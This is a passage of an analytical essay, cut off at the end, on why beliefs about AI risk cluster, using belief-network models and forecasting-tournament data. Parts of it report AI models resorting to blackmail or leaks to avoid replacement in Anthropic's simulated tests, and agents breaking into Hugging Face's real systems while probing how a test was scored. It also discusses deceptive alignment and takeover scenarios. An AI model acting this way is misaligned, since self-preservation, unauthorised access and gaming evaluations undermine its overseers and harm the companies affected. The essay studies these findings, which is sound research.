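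The model could explain why two months of argument barely changed the concerned and sceptical forecasters' estimates, since evidence short of the tipping point has little effect. But people who find the arguments weak would also barely change their minds. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to see how estimates change as the evidence gets stronger. Under hysteresis, they would barely move until the evidence reached the tipping point, where slightly stronger evidence would change them a great deal. Some AI researchers seem to have changed their whole view at once in this way after 2022.

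### The cusp and the role of attention

When m is small, artanh(m) is close to m + m³/3, and the equation becomes

m³/3 − (K − 1)m − h = 0

This is the equation of the cusp, a standard mathematical model of sudden change. Its two controls are the evidence, h, which determines which side a person favours, and the strength of the links, K, which determines whether she changes her mind smoothly or in jumps. On a graph with h on the horizontal axis and K on the vertical, people with two possible stable opinions are inside a wedge. The wedge starts at a point, the cusp, where h = 0 and K = 1, and widens upwards, with its edges at approximately h = ±⅔(K − 1)^1.5. At K = 1.5 the formula gives ±0.24, close to the exact value of ±0.21.

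A person can enter the wedge without learning anything new if K rises. Van der Maas, Dalege and Waldorp (2020), in *The polarization within and across individuals*, use the cusp to approximate a person's network of beliefs and treat attention as K. Someone who seldom thinks about a subject may not notice that her opinions conflict, while someone who thinks about it every day has many chances to reconcile them. In the model, inattentive people therefore change their minds gradually and attentive people suddenly.

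Suppose two people have nearly balanced evidence, with h at 0.05 for one and −0.05 for the other. At K = 0.8, their chances of giving a worried answer are 61% and 39%. If extra attention doubles K to 1.6, those chances become 95% and 5%. This resembles the "mere thought effect", the finding that people's attitudes often become more extreme when they just think about something.

For AI risk, the model predicts the widest split among the people who think about the subject most. The AI Impacts survey results look more like one skewed peak than two, but this is only weak evidence against the model, because many of the researchers surveyed probably give AI risk little thought. Surveying specialists would be a better test, but people who consider the risk negligible rarely choose to specialize in it, so the survey would miss many of them.

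The evidence on attention is thin. Hoffstadt, Smal and colleagues (2025) noted in *Involvement as a Polarizing Factor* that nobody before them had systematically studied the assumed link between involvement and extreme attitudes. In a piece for the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Advanced Study, van der Maas and his colleagues called their paper "just a first attempt". Their full model also lets people influence one another. Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan (2025), in *Opinion Dynamics*, review many other models that do this, in which each point in the network is a person rather than a belief.

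### Beliefs that come in degrees

The split depends on the S-shape of tanh. If beliefs come in degrees and each one changes in proportion to the others, the equation becomes m = Km + h, with the solution m = h/(1 − K). At K = 0.8, the links multiply the effect of the evidence by five, but there is still only one solution. If K is 1 or more, the beliefs have no stable state and grow without limit, which does not produce two camps either.

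A network of continuous beliefs with a joint normal (Gaussian) distribution also has a single peak, however strong the links are, because the logarithm of its probability density is shaped like an upside-down bowl. A researcher who fits a Gaussian network to survey answers has therefore ruled out separate camps in advance. Fitting an Ising network instead requires converting every answer to yes or no, which puts people who say 45% and 55% on opposite sides.

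Many people who study AI risk think in probabilities, and careful reasoning with probabilities would not produce this kind of split. Suppose someone gives even odds on a fast takeoff, and thinks alignment is 70% likely to be hard if takeoff is fast and 30% likely if it is slow. New evidence then raises her estimate for a fast takeoff to 75%. Her estimate that alignment is hard should rise from 50% to 60% and stay there. If she treats that rise as a further reason to expect a fast takeoff, she counts the same evidence twice and goes from 75% to 78%. Repeating the process would raise both estimates a little more each time.

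Reasoning in both directions can be legitimate, since separate evidence about alignment should affect her view of takeoff. But someone who avoided double counting and had no evidence beyond the four-crux network with w = 0.5 would give 50% on every crux. She would also expect the four answers to be mostly worried or mostly unworried, without knowing which. She would end up on one side only if she committed to definite answers or counted her own conclusions as evidence.

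The experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel seem to stay uncertain about what AI will be able to do, though they may hold firmer views on alignment or extinction.

### Links between people and links within a person

Researchers usually estimate an Ising network from a single survey, using differences between people in place of changes within one person. The two can show opposite patterns. Fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have had more practice, but any one typist makes more mistakes when she speeds up. Similarly, people with short timelines may be gloomier about alignment than others. Yet if someone shortens her timelines because language models work so well, Leike's argument gives her a reason to become more hopeful about alignment.

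A network that fits the answers perfectly still doesn't prove that the beliefs affect one another. If all the links have the same strength w, then apart from a constant factor

exp(w Σ xᵢxⱼ) = ∫ exp(−η²/2) × exp(√w η Σ xᵢ) dη

On the left, the beliefs influence one another in pairs. On the right, there are no links between beliefs, and each answer depends only on a hidden trait, η. The table of four cruxes could therefore describe people who never adjust one belief to fit another, but who differ in something like general trust in technology. In the column for w = 0.5, the distribution of that trait would have two peaks.

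Better evidence would come from changing one belief and seeing whether the others follow, as Holyoak and Simon did with Smith's past. An experimenter could test for hysteresis by giving people increasingly strong evidence for a conclusion, then taking it away in the same steps and checking whether they change back at the same level of evidence at which they first changed their minds.

### Beliefs about nuclear energy in Poland

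Researchers have fitted belief networks to attitudes towards election candidates, genetically modified organisms and COVID policies. Smolinski, Januszewicz and colleagues (2023) did the same in *Nuclear Energy Acceptance in Poland* for energy, another subject where people must weigh a possible disaster against large benefits. In December 2022 they telephoned 338 Poles and asked 22 questions, each a choice between two opposite statements. Six were about politics and the climate, eight about renewable energy and the same eight about nuclear energy.

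Beliefs about renewable energy were closely linked. People who considered it safe also tended to think that it would lower prices and could meet most of Poland's needs. But beliefs about whether nuclear energy was safe, lowered prices or made Poland more independent were unrelated to one another. Even the two overall judgments, whether its benefits outweigh its risks and whether it is a good investment, were unrelated. 80% of conservatives called it a good investment, compared with 45% of liberals, but liberals were more likely to think that its benefits outweigh its risks.

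Decades of public argument had therefore not tied beliefs for and against nuclear power into a single package. Beliefs about renewable energy were linked, but they did not divide people into equal camps, since over 80% thought that its benefits outweigh its risks and that it is a good investment. In the Ising model, strong links lead to an even split only if people's other reasons are roughly balanced. If those reasons strongly favor one side, nearly everyone ends up on it.

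Some of the missing links may be real but weak, because the method sets weak links to zero and a sample of 338 people is small for a network with 231 possible links. Smolinski and colleagues also warn that the sizes of the remaining links can be compared with one another but have no absolute meaning. Their results therefore can't show whether K is above 1 for either kind of energy, which determines whether opinion would split.

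Of the surveys discussed so far, Field's network of experts' beliefs about AI risk comes closest to an Ising network, but it is built from ordinary correlations. Field's experiment did not show whether a change in one belief spreads to the others, because its short texts hardly changed any of them.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel could provide better data because it surveys the same experts repeatedly. If it regularly asked them about all four cruxes, researchers could see whether an expert who changes her mind about takeoff later changes her mind about alignment and institutions, and whether she does so gradually or all at once.

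## Trust in theoretical argument and trust in past patterns

Beliefs about AI risk may be correlated because people adjust them to fit one another, but a hidden trait can produce the same correlations. One plausible trait is a person's attitude to evidence. Much of the case for worrying about takeoff speed, goals and alignment is theoretical, because nobody has yet observed an AI system far more intelligent than people. Someone who distrusts theoretical arguments could therefore be unworried about all three without considering how they are related.

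### Three ways to forecast AI

People who make forecasts about AI rely on three main methods:

- Theoretical argument proceeds in several steps from general principles, such as the principle that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources.
- Trend extrapolation extends a measured series, such as AI systems' scores on a test, into the future.
- Base rates are the frequencies of similar events in history, such as how often a new technology has transformed the economy within a decade. To use one, a forecaster has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases that count as similar.

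In *More Is Different for AI*, Steinhardt (2022) contrasts two approaches that roughly match the first two methods. "Engineering" starts from existing AI systems and looks for problems that are already serious or will probably get worse. "Philosophy" starts from the limit of very advanced systems and takes thought experiments seriously, including Nick Bostrom's imagined AI that turns everything into paperclips.

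The engineers and the philosophers both consider misaligned objectives an important problem, the engineers because of cases like Facebook's recommender system and the philosophers because of conceptual arguments. But the philosophers are more confident that the problem is big, and think it could threaten humanity's existence. They also tend to see the failures of self-driving cars as temporary faults that more data will fix, and worry more about situations where people can't supply the right data even in principle.

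Steinhardt started out mostly as an engineer, and estimated the typical machine-learning researcher's sympathy for Philosophy at about 0%. He defends thought experiments on empirical grounds. Some abilities, such as arithmetic, appeared abruptly as language models grew, so anyone who extrapolates from the history of the field should expect future systems to differ in kind from current ones. He also thinks the philosophers underrate data, because researchers can learn a lot about later systems from well-chosen experiments on today's.

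A commenter on *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, the next post in the series, objected that all of Steinhardt's evidence for abrupt changes came from engineering and none showed philosophers making better predictions. The reply was that each approach has its own strengths, and that researchers should move from about 95% empiricism to a split closer to even. If that advice makes sense, trust in theory and trust in data are separate attitudes, and a person can have a lot of both.

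### The case from theory and its critics

Yudkowsky and Soares rely mostly on theory in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that because developers train AI systems instead of designing them, they can't choose the motives behind useful behaviour. They too compare training to natural selection, which left humans liking sweet food so much that they invented calorie-free sweeteners. They argue that an AI system whose wants had drifted that far from its training would have no reason to keep people alive, and that a sufficiently intelligent one would get what it wanted.

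They don't claim to know when or how this would happen. They think the outcome is easier to predict than the route, just as you can predict that an ice cube will melt in hot water without knowing where each molecule will go. But the prediction about ice rests on thermodynamics, which physicists have tested for well over a century. Critics doubt the argument because no theory of what goals an AI gets from training has a comparable record.

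In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor find no sound basis for estimates of existential risk from AI. Nobody has a reference class for extinction caused by AI comparable to the records of millions of drivers that car insurers use. AI researchers also have no theory equivalent to the physics that helps astronomers estimate the danger from asteroids. The estimates therefore rest on forecasters' personal judgment, and nobody can check how good a forecaster is at predicting a kind of event that has never happened.

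This objection applies equally to estimates of 0.12% and 20%. A government can't avoid the problem by refusing to use numbers, because any decision about how much to spend on safety involves a judgment about how large the risk is. Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on a reference class when they compare AI to electricity and the internet, although they use it to describe how AI will spread, not to calculate a probability of extinction.

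In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope dispute a theoretical argument that an AI system that behaves well in training is probably pretending. The argument is that far more possible goals would lead a system to feign good behaviour during training, in order to gain power later, than would lead it to behave well sincerely. Belrose and Pope answer that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. Almost all the mathematical functions that fit a network's training data give nonsense on new data, yet trained networks usually handle new data well.

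Hubinger replied that they should have counted the settings of a network's parameters. Many more settings produce simple functions than complicated ones, so someone who counts settings will correctly predict that networks perform well on new data. This defends counting as a method but does not prove the original claim, whose defenders still have to show that feigned good behaviour is simple for a network to learn.

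The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study also used a counting argument, but in the opposite direction. They said that few of an AI system's possible goals would require getting rid of people. Belrose and Pope's objection applies equally to this argument. People who say they distrust theoretical arguments may distrust only those with alarming conclusions.

### What the 2023 forecasters accepted as evidence

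Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that the concerned forecasters gave more weight to arguments with several logical steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help much in predicting the future. One sceptic, called Blake in the report, said that "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory", except when the theory is firmly based on something like mathematics. Another said that discussing thought experiments at college had taught him to be very wary of them.

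The main numerical example is the question about an in-principle theoretical solution to alignment. Both groups' medians put the chance of such a solution at 5%. It would lower the concerned group's median risk estimate to 2%, from 25% when the study began, and leave the sceptics' unchanged. An equally large fall in log-odds would have taken the sceptics' median from 0.10% to about 0.006%.

Distrust of theory is only one possible reason why the sceptics didn't change their views. Experts chosen by the concerned group were to decide whether the solution counted, so a sceptic could have ignored the result because she distrusted those experts.

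The groups also feared different things. In a separate set of questions, the sceptics' median chance of extinction by 2100 was 0.03% from people misusing AI, 0.02% from AI causing it intentionally and 0.01% from AI causing it accidentally. The concerned group's medians were 0.5%, 12% and 3%. If we add the medians, misuse makes up about half of the sceptics' total but only about 3% of the concerned group's. Solving alignment doesn't stop people from misusing AI, so it should lower the concerned group's estimate by a much larger factor than the sceptics', whatever either group thinks of theoretical argument. It should still roughly halve the sceptics' estimate, but the median sceptic reported no change.

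The groups' other forecasts for 2030 fit the idea of a general attitude to theory only partly:

| Event by 2030 | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves new mathematical problems | 10% | 20% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 10% |
| Four peer-reviewed demonstrations of instrumental convergence | 65% | 14% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% |
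| US government requires tests before deployment | 80% | 10% |

The concerned group gave much higher probabilities to the two events that the theory of instrumental convergence predicts, and a lower probability to progress in mathematics. But the groups differed most, in percentage points, on government testing, which has little to do with that theory.

Both groups used base rates. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from what happened to other animals after humans arrived, including the loss of large mammals on most continents. One concerned participant even lowered her estimate of the risk after learning more about how often other species had died out once humans appeared.

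Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claims are extraordinary. Sceptics thought it extraordinary to claim that AI will kill a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while concerned participants thought it extraordinary to claim that people will go on living safely alongside something more intelligent than they are. The principle can't settle this disagreement, because each person applies it only after choosing a reference class.

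The two groups also disagreed about whose reasoning to trust. Seven of the nine sceptics who considered the question said they wouldn't change their estimates at all if prominent alignment researchers halved theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues think that participants treated a change of mind as a sign of new evidence, and that each group expected only its own kind of expert to respond to evidence properly. They don't know where these habits come from, but suggest that professional training, personality and social incentives may all contribute.

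### Testing for a common cause

Suppose trust in theoretical argument is the only reason why three beliefs go together: that takeoff will be fast, that alignment is hard and that AI systems will pursue goals. Suppose also that the beliefs' loadings, which here are their correlations with that trust, are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The correlation between any two beliefs should then be the product of their loadings:

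- Takeoff and alignment: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56
- Takeoff and goals: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48
- Alignment and goals: 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42

Among people who trust theory equally, these correlations should vanish. If r is the correlation between two beliefs with loadings λ₁ and λ₂, the correlation that remains once trust is held fixed is

(r − λ₁λ₂) / √((1 − λ₁²)(1 − λ₂²))

and the top line is zero for all three pairs.

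A survey that found correlations of 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42 would prove very little, because three loadings can reproduce most sets of three positive correlations. A fourth belief makes a real test possible. If its loading is 0.5, its correlations with the other three should be 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. Researchers can then divide the four beliefs into two pairs in three different ways and multiply the two correlations each time. The answers should agree:

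0.56 × 0.30 = 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168

Even if they do, the shared cause could be general worry or distrust of technology. To find out whether the cause is trust in theory, researchers would have to measure that trust separately, with questions that aren't about AI. For example, they could ask people to judge theoretical predictions in economics or biology without telling them how the predictions turned out.

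Any such measure would be noisy. If trust in theory fully explained the three correlations, but only 70% of the measure's variation reflected real differences between people, controlling for the measure would reduce the correlations to 0.28, 0.22 and 0.18 instead of zero. Researchers who ignored the noise would wrongly conclude that something else linked the beliefs.

The test also can't show whether trust in theory came first. If a person's view of takeoff shaped her trust in theory, and that trust then shaped her other beliefs, the correlations would vanish in the same way. This could easily happen, since people who convicted a defendant in the mock trial experiments became more confident in general claims about witnesses. People who become worried about AI may likewise come to trust theoretical arguments more.

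No published study appears to have run this test on beliefs about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues considered a detailed analysis of worldviews beyond the scope of their project, and their 22 participants would have been a poor sample for it because they were selected for disagreeing about the risk. Truong, Puranam and Koçak did not count disputes about evidence separately. The proposal that one attitude to evidence causes many beliefs about AI therefore rests on observations of how people argue.

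### Why "theory against evidence" is now too simple

A good questionnaire would have to score the three forecasting methods separately, because they no longer neatly separate the worried from the unworried. In 2023, concerned forecasters already cited the steep trend in AI progress as one of their best arguments, and one of these forecasters listed doubts about extrapolating trends among the sceptics' best arguments.

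Since then the trends have become a major part of the case for short timelines. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) measured tasks by how long they take skilled people, and tracked the length at which AI systems succeed half the time. This length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster from 2024. Growing from one hour to a month of full-time work (167 hours) requires 7.4 doublings, which would take 4.3 years at seven months per doubling, or 2.5 years at four.

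The AI Futures Project uses METR's measurements to forecast when an "Automated Coder" will exist, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the project's timelines have become slightly shorter. The forecasters still have to decide how long a task such a system must be able to do, and whether the doubling time will stay the same, so they need theory as well as data. But a person could accept their forecast without trusting any argument about what goals AI systems will have.

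People who expect slow change also use theory. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, argue that a lack of real-world data will hold back self-improving AI, which is a causal reason why a measured trend should slow.

Misaligned behaviour has now been observed as well as theorised. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested 16 leading AI models in simulated companies. Models from every developer sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when they had no other way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 agents took part and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

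These cases support the theory's claim that AI systems will seek access and influence as a means to other goals. They are weaker evidence for the rest of the theory, because the companies in Anthropic's tests were fictional and agents that seek information about how a test is scored are very different from a system with lasting goals that could overpower humanity. A sceptic who had asked for evidence should now be more worried, but how much more depends on how far she expects the behaviour to carry over to more capable systems, and she needs theory to help her judge that.

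### Do accurate forecasters worry more or less?

If one attitude to evidence produced better forecasts, the people who did best on short-range questions might deserve more trust on long-range ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) compares forecasts from its 2022 tournament with the outcomes of the 38 questions, out of 172, that had been resolved by then. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

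| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, they would together favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But all four probably have the same cause, unexpectedly fast progress in language models, so together they favour that view by not much more than about 3 to 1.

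The experts also expected faster change in technologies where it didn't happen. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the experts' median forecast had been $3.50 and the superforecasters' $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes, while the experts had forecast 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. The AI experts and the climate experts were different people, but this pattern suggests that the experts did better on AI partly because they expected more change from technology in general. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

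Individual forecasters failed to beat either of two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but there was still no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation. This is weaker support for relying on past patterns than it seems, because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't occur, and simple rules will look accurate on such questions until something unprecedented happens.

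The correlations between short-run accuracy and long-run estimates of risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If trust in past patterns made people both accurate in the short run and calm about the long run, the most accurate forecasters should have given lower estimates, but they didn't. With only 38 questions, many of them not about AI, a weak relationship could have gone undetected. But the results give no reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% to the AI experts' 3%, or the reverse.

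Forecasts over a single year have been better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts with results on five tests:

| Test | Score when forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
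| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts were too low on cybersecurity and computer use, too high on software and nearly exact on the other two. FrontierMath was easier to predict than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the score from 2% to 24%.

In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported on the eighth round of its expert panel. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters had expected slower progress than the experts, with an AI winning the mathematical olympiad in 2035 instead of 2030.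 The questions and many of the people were different, but superforecasters can apparently doubt that AI will cause extinction without expecting AI to develop more slowly than experts do.

More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists, which the superforecasters gave a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by nine to one, but a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one, because both groups expected it.

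## Beliefs about institutions and beliefs about alignment

Trust in theoretical argument might explain why someone worries about takeoff, goals and alignment together, but it doesn't obviously explain their views on how well governments and companies will cope. Yet people who think alignment is hard often expect institutions to fail too. Yael, one of the concerned forecasters Rosenberg and colleagues recruited in 2023, gave both as reasons for worry: "alignment looks really hard, civilizational coordination also looks hard". Carlsmith looked for a feature of the world that would make the two go together and couldn't find one.

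### What the 2023 forecasters expected of society

The two groups disagreed about whether society would respond adequately to dangerous AI. The sceptics expected people to react to visible danger. One of them, James, compared humanity to an immune system. If an AI system did something bad by 2030, that alone wouldn't raise his estimate of the risk, because the harm would provoke a response. After seeing how governments reacted to ChatGPT and GPT-4, another sceptic had become more confident that they would regulate AI.

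The concerned forecasters replied that efforts to control nuclear weapons and limit climate change had fallen short, and that regulation usually comes years after the first problems. One of them, Riley, added that a company may accept a small chance of causing a catastrophe in return for a much larger chance of great wealth, because it keeps the wealth while everyone shares the risk.

James noticed that the two sides' forecasts might depend on each other. His estimate was low partly because safety researchers were worried enough to work on the problem, and their estimates might be high partly because people like him weren't worried.

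The three concerned forecasters who lowered their estimates because of growing attention to AI risk did so by very different amounts. One went from 60% to 30%, which divides the odds by 3.5. The others went from 25% to 20% and from 21% to 18%. The last forecaster had not really included regulation in the original estimate, so a person's risk estimate may reflect hardly any view about institutions.

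Some sceptics also changed their estimates because of what they expected society to do. One lowered their estimate because regulation seemed likely to restrict open-source work and slow AI down. Another raised theirs from 0.10% to 0.12%, partly because AI might become so useful that people would be unwilling to restrict it.

The concerned group was not generally more pessimistic about whether governments would act. The table shows each group's median forecasts for 2030. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy proposed the 12 policies in the first two rows.

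| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| US adopts at least four of 12 AI policies (ten-minute forecast) | 65% | 15% |
| US adopts at least five of the same 12 (one-hour forecast) | 36% | 50% |
| An intergovernmental AI safety body includes the US and China | 25% | 15% |
| Countries enforce a pause in AI research of at least six months | 5% | 3% |

The concerned group's median was higher in three of the four rows, and also for compulsory testing. The first two rows show how rough these forecasts are. The sceptics' median for five policies was over three times their median for four, even though five can't be more likely than four.

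The concerned forecasters doubted whether government action would be enough. All 11 said they would lower their estimates if the US adopted five of the policies, but their median would still be 18%, compared with 28% if it didn't. Six of the 11 sceptics would also lower theirs, and the sceptics' median would be 0.10% instead of 0.14%. These figures don't isolate the effect of the policies, because a government might adopt them only after AI had become more alarming.

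People who think alignment is hard might be more likely than others to expect new laws, but less likely to expect those laws to work. A survey about institutions could therefore get opposite results depending on whether it measures expectations that laws will pass or that they will work.

### Nobody seems to have measured the correlation

No published survey appears to have asked the same people how hard alignment is and how well institutions will respond, and then reported the correlation. None of Field's nine statements is mainly about institutions. The data from the 2023 study are public in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* repository, so anyone could compare each participant's forecasts about regulation with their forecasts about a solution to alignment. But the organisers chose participants for their opposed views on risk, which would distort the result.

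Reviews of Carlsmith's argument weakly suggest that beliefs about alignment and beliefs about institutions are linked. His third premise is about how hard alignment is. His fifth is that AI systems that have already done great damage go on to disempower humanity, which depends partly on how well people respond. The probabilities given by Carlsmith, Lifland, Garfinkel and the anonymous engineer fall in the same order on both premises, but with only four people this would happen by chance one time in 24. The superforecasters who reviewed the argument don't fit the pattern, since their median was higher than Carlsmith's probability on the third premise and lower on the fifth.

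A low estimate of the risk doesn't require optimism about either question. In a recorded call, the sceptic Blake told a concerned forecaster called Wesley that current safeguards didn't seem sufficient, and that future ones would probably be "haphazard and partially effective", but still put the risk at about one in a thousand. Wesley thought humanity would be fine if researchers solved two technical problems in alignment, and would have roughly even chances if they didn't, so he couldn't see how Blake reached such a low number. The moderator suggested that Blake was assigning most of the probability to outcomes nobody had thought of, and Wesley asked why nearly all of those should be good.

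### Two beliefs and four estimates

Suppose catastrophe requires alignment to be hard and institutions to fail at dealing with it. Each person estimates the probability that alignment is hard and the probability that institutions fail if it is. On each question, half the people answer 20% and half answer 80%. The last three columns show how many people hold each combination of answers at different correlations between the two.

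| Alignment is hard | Institutions fail, if it is | Risk | No correlation | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 4% | 25% | 37.5% | 50% |
| 20% | 80% | 16% | 25% | 12.5% | 0% |
| 80% | 20% | 16% | 25% | 12.5% | 0% |
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 25% | 37.5% | 50% |

If the answers are unrelated, half the population puts the risk at 16%, and the average estimate is 25%. If the answers are perfectly correlated, everyone puts the risk at either 4% or 64%, and the average rises to 34%.

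The two kinds of people at 16% agree on the risk for opposite reasons. If both learned for certain that alignment is hard, the one who trusts institutions would raise their estimate from 16% to 20%, while the one who distrusts them would raise it to 80%. When the beliefs come as a bundle, the debate lacks both kinds of people, and they are the ones who could show whether a disagreement is about technology or about politics.

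### Hard for whom?

People may judge how hard alignment is by the effort they expect institutions to make. Suppose two researchers agree that six months of serious work has a 20% chance of solving alignment, and that three years has a 70% chance. If one expects developers to allow three years and the other expects six months, the first will put the chance of solving alignment in time at 70% and the second at 20%, even though they agree about the technical problem.

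Some of the 2023 forecasters reasoned this way. Teshi, who was concerned, said that AI companies would have to be "exceptionally careful & paranoid" to succeed, and that they wouldn't be. James thought that experts underestimated both how many guardrails people would build and "the merit of very good but not perfect guardrails". Each had a view on how much care the problem needs and another on how much it will get, and in each case both views supported the same conclusion about risk.

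Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, makes the role of effort explicit. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes five situations with progressively less political will:

- Plan A relies on strong international cooperation, which gives researchers about ten years for safety work.
- Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years.
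- Under Plan C, the leading company spends its lead of two to nine months on the problem.
- Plan D leaves the work to a small team inside a company, with limited computing power.
- In Plan E there is almost no dedicated effort, so the priority is to build political will.

The estimated risk of an AI takeover runs from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. That is a 40-fold difference in odds, or about 70% of the log-odds gap between the medians of the concerned and sceptical groups. The same person made all five estimates, so differences in institutional effort can apparently produce a very large spread without any disagreement about the technical problem. Some of the spread may have other causes, because a world capable of Plan A would probably also handle AI better in ways the plan doesn't mention.

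Greenblatt recommends working mainly on Plans C and D. But people who don't expect institutions to do well by default can still think about what success would require. Greenblatt and the team behind *AI 2027* have also published "Plan A". thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* presents it as their positive vision.

A survey could test this explanation by specifying how much effort goes into alignment. For example, it could ask how likely researchers would be to solve alignment if the leading developers gave them three years and half their computing power. If expected effort explains the correlation, people who distrust institutions should give about the same answers as everyone else.

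### Too little time for engineers and regulators

A fast takeoff leaves less time to fix technical faults and pass laws, so beliefs about speed could produce the correlation by themselves. Suppose researchers need three years to develop a safety technique and a parliament needs two years to pass a law. Someone who expects the transition to last ten years can be relaxed about both, while someone who expects it to last one year should worry about both.

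Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, gave an optimistic version of this argument in a conversation published by AI Impacts in 2019. He expected AI to improve gradually, so that developers would see problems in weaker systems and fix them, and he thought other researchers would take the risks seriously once they had concrete evidence. He estimated about a 90% chance that things would go well even without extra work by people focused on the long-term future.

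Researchers could test this by having respondents answer both questions twice, once assuming a one-year takeoff and once assuming a ten-year takeoff. If beliefs about takeoff speed cause the correlation, it should mostly disappear within each scenario.

### Expecting things to go badly

Someone may also be generally pessimistic, and expect both engineers and politicians to fail at difficult tasks. In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Yudkowsky gives reasons unrelated to AI to expect institutions to fail. He argues that societies leave serious problems unsolved if the people who could act have nothing to gain, if decision-makers can't tell which experts are right, or if no one can improve matters unless many others change at the same time. A race between AI companies is an example of the last of these. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), which is mostly about technical obstacles to alignment, he also wrote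 that the current situation is "not what a surviving world looks like", because a surviving world would have a plan.

This is a considered view of institutions, not just gloominess, but it could affect other beliefs as a gloomy temperament would. Someone who thinks institutions routinely reward the wrong work will also expect them to fund the wrong alignment research.

The evidence for general pessimism is mixed. Rosenberg and colleagues note that in the 2022 tournament the experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters for every extinction risk, including nuclear weapons and biological threats. That suggests a general difference in outlook, although the gap was much larger for AI. But a generally pessimistic group would be unlikely to give higher chances of government action, as the concerned forecasters mostly did in 2023. The sceptics also thought serious harm from AI after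 2200 was much more likely than the concerned group did, so they were not especially optimistic about the distant future.

Researchers could test this better by asking people about other subjects, such as whether engineers will make fusion power cheap and whether governments will handle the next pandemic well. If general pessimism explains the correlation, the correlation should be weaker among people who give similar answers to these questions.

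### Who joins the debate

Even if beliefs about institutions and beliefs about alignment are unrelated among AI researchers, they may be correlated among those who write and speak about AI risk. A researcher who thinks alignment is hard may see no reason to change jobs if they trust governments to insist on a solution. They have a stronger reason to get involved if they think governments will fail.

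Suppose equal numbers of researchers hold each of the four combinations of beliefs, so that the correlation is zero. The correlation among those who join the debate then depends on who is most likely to join:

| Who is four times as likely to join as everyone else | Correlation among those who join |
|---|---|
| People who hold both worried beliefs | 0.3 |
| People who hold both or neither | 0.6 |
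| People who hold at least one | −0.3 |

The middle row may be closest to public debate, since organisers and journalists often look for people from opposite ends. The last row shows that selection can also work in the other direction. If worrying about either question is enough to make people join, those who join because of one worry will often lack the other.

If this explanation is right, the correlation should be stronger among public commentators than in a random sample of AI researchers. AI Impacts already contacts thousands of researchers without regard to their opinions, so adding two questions to its next survey could provide the comparison.

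### When alignment succeeds and institutions fail

The example with four estimates assumes that humanity is safe if alignment is easy. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, disputes this. Economies, states and cultures serve people's interests partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less need to keep people satisfied, and votes and consumer choices may lose much of their force. Changes in one area can speed up changes in another, as when companies that no longer rely on workers lobby for laws that suit them. People could permanently lose their influence without any AI system deciding to seize power.

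The sceptic who thought AI might become too useful to restrict was worried about something similar, but put the risk at only 0.12%.

This possibility adds another term to the calculation:

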